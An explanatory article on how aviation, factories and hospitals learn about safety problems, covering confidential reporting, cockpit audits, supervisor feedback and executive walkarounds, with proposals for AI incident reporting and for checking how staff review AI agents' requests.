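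NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA can't fix the reported hazards itself, but by the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organizations that could. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

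The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. The FAA warns against using the reports to study trends, because many people who see a problem never report it and some file mainly to protect themselves. The immunity that encourages reporting also skews which mistakes are reported, because pilots have more reason to report a mistake that could lose them their licence than one that carries no penalty.

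### Close calls that nobody reported

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. Her testimony to Congress, Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, includes pilots' reports and automatic measurements from the years before the crash. The table converts them to yearly averages, though the periods they cover differ somewhat.

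| Near Reagan National | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, in one reporting system | 18 |
| Helicopters on two main routes coming within 500 feet of an airplane | 67 |
| Cockpit systems telling pilots how to avoid another aircraft | 180 |
| Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 4,680 |

Many of the 4,680 encounters were probably harmless, and other systems held more reports. But even if all 18 reports concerned the 67 closest encounters, about three quarters of those 67 went unreported in that system. A manager who relied on it would have thought close calls were much rarer than they were.

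More data alone would not have prevented the crash. The FAA's own software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff mainly checked whether these events complied with the rules and classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. A group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the helicopter route after a near collision in 2013. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors didn't adopt it. The group also asked to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA replied that such markings were for traffic on the ground.

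Controllers had a confidential reporting system too, yet some staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One safety specialist would not talk to the NTSB until her retirement was final. The NTSB found that the crash's probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations.

### Watching ordinary flights

If pilots report 200 checklist errors, their airline can't tell from the reports alone whether that is most of the errors or one in a hundred. Line operations safety audits measure how often errors occur by putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

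The method began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used what it had taught them about teamwork. Training sessions and regular checks showed what pilots could do when someone was assessing them, but not what they usually did. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, describe the rules that they and others developed to get honest results:

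- Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot.
- A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason. Many refusals are a sign of distrust, and the airline should suspend the audit.
- Most observers are ordinary pilots from the airline, chosen from names that both management and the union put forward.
- Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers.
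- The airline tells its pilots what the audit found and what it will change.

Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot disciplined over anything seen on more than 2,200 audited flights.

Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year, and observers who join 300 of them see a checklist error on 60 (20%). The airline can then estimate that about 20,000 flights a year have such an error. If pilots filed 200 reports of these errors that year, they reported about one in 100. If reports later rose, a second round of observations would show whether pilots were making more errors or reporting a larger share of them.

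Reports are still necessary, because 300 flights are too few to reveal a rare hazard, such as a confusing taxiway marking at one airport. Audits also take a lot of work. Observers often need three or four hours to write up a flight and shouldn't observe more than about 15, so 300 flights require about 20 observers and 1,000 hours of writing.

The best-known before-and-after result comes from Continental Airlines, which audited its flights in 1996, trained all its pilots in managing errors, made other changes, and repeated the audit in 2000. Approaches to landing that broke the airline's criteria had fallen by 70%, and pilots used checklists better. Both audits had observers, so their presence probably doesn't explain the improvement, unless pilots had learned what observers looked for. But there was no comparison airline, and the account comes from Continental's own manager of human factors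 training. The FAA repeats the result but cites Klinect and colleagues, so its account isn't independent confirmation.

Audits can also reveal things that pilots would rarely report. By 2013 the method's developers had more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, and Werfelman (2013) reports that crews often broke procedures on purpose. Crews that did so were two to three times as likely to make other, unintentional errors or to mishandle a threat to the flight. Pilots skipped checklists in front of an observer, which suggests that many of them believed the promise that they would not be punished.

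### Feedback for supervisors

Factory supervisors may not know how rarely they mention safety. In an experiment by the psychologist Dov Zohar, published in 2002, researchers repeatedly asked workers at a metal processing plant about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Safety had come up in only 9% of the conversations. Supervisors of 18 work groups then received their own figures every week, and their bosses told them that safety was a high priority.

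*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that in groups whose supervisors received feedback, the share of conversations about safety rose to an average of 58% and minor injuries fell significantly. Minor injuries did not change in 18 groups whose supervisors received no feedback.

Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at three companies. Workers filled in short forms about recent conversations, and researchers watched how safely they worked. For three months, supervisors and their bosses saw the results every two weeks. The table compares conversations and behaviour before the feedback with the levels they eventually reached, in most cases by the end of a four-month follow-up.

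| Workplace | Conversations about safety, before | After | Unsafe behaviour, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining | 35% | 70% | 20% | Near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% | 65% | 30% | Near zero |
| Baked goods plant | 54% | 68% | 16% | Near zero |
| Milk products plant | 15% | Nearly 50% | Higher | Nearly 30% |

These three studies had no comparison groups and did not report injuries. Workers also saw the researchers twice a week, which may have improved their behaviour. But at the follow-up, after the feedback had stopped, supervisors at the refinery and the milk plant were still talking about safety more and more often. Zohar and Luria attribute this to senior managers, who had learned from the results that supervisors could improve safety without losing output.

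The milk plant improved least on keeping doors shut. Workers with carts or forklifts had to stop twice at every door, so many jammed the doors open. They were still doing so about 40% of the time at the end. Reading an agent's requests also slows people down many times a day, so getting them to do it may be just as hard.

A later randomized trial used much less feedback. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) gave supervisors just two individual sessions, based on reports from seven to nine of each supervisor's workers. They compared 14 work groups with 14 others and had safety experts audit the groups without knowing which were which. They concluded that changing supervisors' messages can improve safety climate, and noted that the method was cheap because graduate students ran the sessions with simple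 bar graphs.

### Executives on the wards

Many US and British hospitals have sent senior managers to the wards to watch the work and ask staff about problems. The practice spread after one health care system reported that such visits had improved its safety climate, but the early evidence was weaker than it looked. In a later study of seven hospitals, only two continued the visits for three years. Those two reported better staff perceptions of safety, but the study gave no results for the other five. An earlier trial found an improvement only among staff who had taken part in a visit.

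Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly selected hospitals to run an 18-month programme. Senior managers each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching the work in one area, such as an emergency department. Many also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. The managers then discussed what they had learned, decided what to fix, and moved on to another area after about three months.

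On a five-point scale, nurses rated how well quality and safety were improving. In the 56 areas with the programme, the average fell from 3.78 to 3.69, while in 138 similar areas at other hospitals it stayed at 3.8. After adjustment for other differences, the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.33.

The effect is small and doesn't show that patients were less safe. Hospitals refused to share their incident records, so Tucker and Singer relied on nurses' opinions. Managers' questions may also have drawn nurses' attention to problems they had stopped noticing, in which case the lower ratings could have been more accurate. Tucker and Singer think it more likely that managers raised hopes and then disappointed them. On average, staff and managers identified 19 problems in each area and acted on 11.

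The areas with the largest changes support that explanation. On one ward, nurses said two people couldn't prepare medicines at once in the tiny medication room, and managers moved it to a larger space. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department at another hospital, the manager spent the whole staff meeting ranking the problems, and the hospital solved none of them. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

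Areas improved more when a larger share of the problems they solved were easy, and when a senior manager was responsible for more of the fixes. The paper reports that a 27-percentage-point increase in the share of easy problems went with a gain of a full point. Its own regression implies a gain of about 0.27 points, because a full point would require going from no easy problems to only easy ones. The gain is about 0.18 points for a 23-percentage-point increase in the share of fixes that senior managers were responsible for. The hospitals chose their own approach, so better-run areas may simply have done more of both.

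Solving the most serious problems had no detectable effect on the ratings. However, only 24 areas had ranked their problems, and they had solved 88% of the most serious ones on average, which left little variation to study. The result therefore doesn't show that a company with AI agents can fix confusing menus first and leave an agent with permission to delete customer records.

### Why some feedback helped and some backfired

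The successful programmes made it safe to report problems, got managers to act, and let staff see the result. Most of the failures lacked at least one of these. Near Reagan National, some people were afraid to speak up, and those who did got neither action nor an explanation. In the weaker hospital areas, staff reported problems and then saw managers rank them.

In an earlier analysis of the same hospital experiment, however, Tucker and Singer (2010), in *Going Through the Motions*, found that safety climate got worse where managers told staff about more of the actions they had taken. They suspect that many of those actions were superficial or punitive. In one emergency department, 13 of the 22 problems were managers' own complaints, such as staff not washing their hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff", which staff were unlikely to find reassuring.

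The evidence that acting on problems helps is also mixed. The 2010 analysis found that climate improved where managers acted on a larger share of problems, but the 2013 analysis found no reliable link between the share of problems solved and nurses' ratings of improvement. The two used different measures, so both could be right. Even so, a company shouldn't expect that resolving more problems will be enough to win over its staff.

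The supervisors in Zohar's study also had an easier job than the hospital executives. They only had to change what they talked about, which they could do the same day. They saw their results regularly, and their bosses asked about them. The executives collected long lists of problems, many of which needed money or another department's help, and then moved on to a new area.

None of these studies measured a control gap, because none compared how safe managers believed the work was with how safe it actually was. The audits at Continental and the feedback to supervisors seem to have improved the work, which would narrow the gap if managers' claims stayed the same. Better information could plausibly also make managers claim less, but these studies did not test that.

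### Reporting schemes for AI incidents

Public collections of AI incidents already exist, including a monitor run by the OECD, but they lack the legal guarantees of confidentiality that made ASRS work. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) points out this gap and proposes a system with such guarantees. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub modelled partly on ASRS.

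*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It identifies choices such as who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. These choices affect one another. A legal duty to report might suit a serious accident, which is hard to hide, but a near miss that only one person noticed will probably stay secret unless that person wants to report it.

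The most ambitious proposal in August 2026 was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 120 organizations back it, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. SAFE lists nine kinds of evidence to keep after an incident, including prompts, permissions and records of human approval. Investigators would also need to know what the person who approved an action saw, and for how long.

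Accascina supports SAFE but notes that nobody in it has NASA's role. Participating organizations would run the exchange, and governments could only observe. He wants individual reports kept confidential and the lessons published, with narrow exceptions, so that a company can't withhold a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on the article, doubted that lawmakers would give AI companies the immunity that pilots get. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone's report, but the public often learns of an AI incident only when the company chooses to disclose it. The Reagan National case supports his second point, because investigators needed radar records to show how much had gone unreported.

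### What a company could try with its agents

A company can decide not to discipline staff for honest mistakes without waiting for a national scheme. The methods below have a track record in other fields, but the versions for AI agents are still proposals.

| Method | Evidence elsewhere | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | Decades of use in aviation, without a controlled trial | Protected reports of near misses |
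| Observation of normal work | Before-and-after results at one airline | Observation of ordinary agent sessions |
| Feedback to supervisors | Comparison groups and a randomized trial | Feedback to team leads on how well their teams review |
| Executive visits | A randomized trial with a slightly negative average effect | Visits only if executives will fix what they find |

Protected reports would need a different promise from the one pilots get. NASA can destroy a report, but a company's log will still show who approved a harmful command, so the company would have to promise not to use that log against anyone who reports promptly. The promise should also cover people who approved a request without reading it. If managers treated approving without reading as a deliberate violation, they would hear little about one of the most common failures.

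To audit ordinary sessions, trained colleagues could watch 200 chosen at random and note what the agent got wrong, whether the user noticed, and what the user did about it. By watching live, they would also see whether people open a request before approving it, which they couldn't learn from a log. But 200 sessions may well contain no dangerous request, so the company would still need seeded tests to find out how people respond to one.

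Team leads could get feedback every two weeks, as Zohar's supervisors did. Feedback based only on seeded tests would be too noisy. A team that catches half of all dangerous requests will catch between three and seven out of ten about 89% of the time, so a lead could be praised one month and blamed the next for the same work. Asking the team whether the lead's last remark about the agents concerned speed or careful checking would help. If the company gave feedback to a random half of its teams first, it could find out whether the feedback improved their catch rate.

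Leads should also write down why they relax a check, because a lead who has to give a reason for switching off approval prompts may decide to leave them on. In 2023 the control tower at Reagan National stopped requiring supervisors to log the time and reason when they combined the helicopter controller's job with another. The NTSB concluded that this made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although enough staff were available to split the work.

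A company should give someone the time and authority to fix reported problems before it invites reports. Sara Singer, who helped run the hospital experiment, advises hospitals to do something else if they won't commit fully to executive visits. She says in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that asking about problems and then ignoring them creates "a negative spiral around safety culture". If a company's engineers can fix five problems a month, the company would do better to ask two teams for reports and fix the problems those teams raise than to ask all forty and leave most of them waiting.
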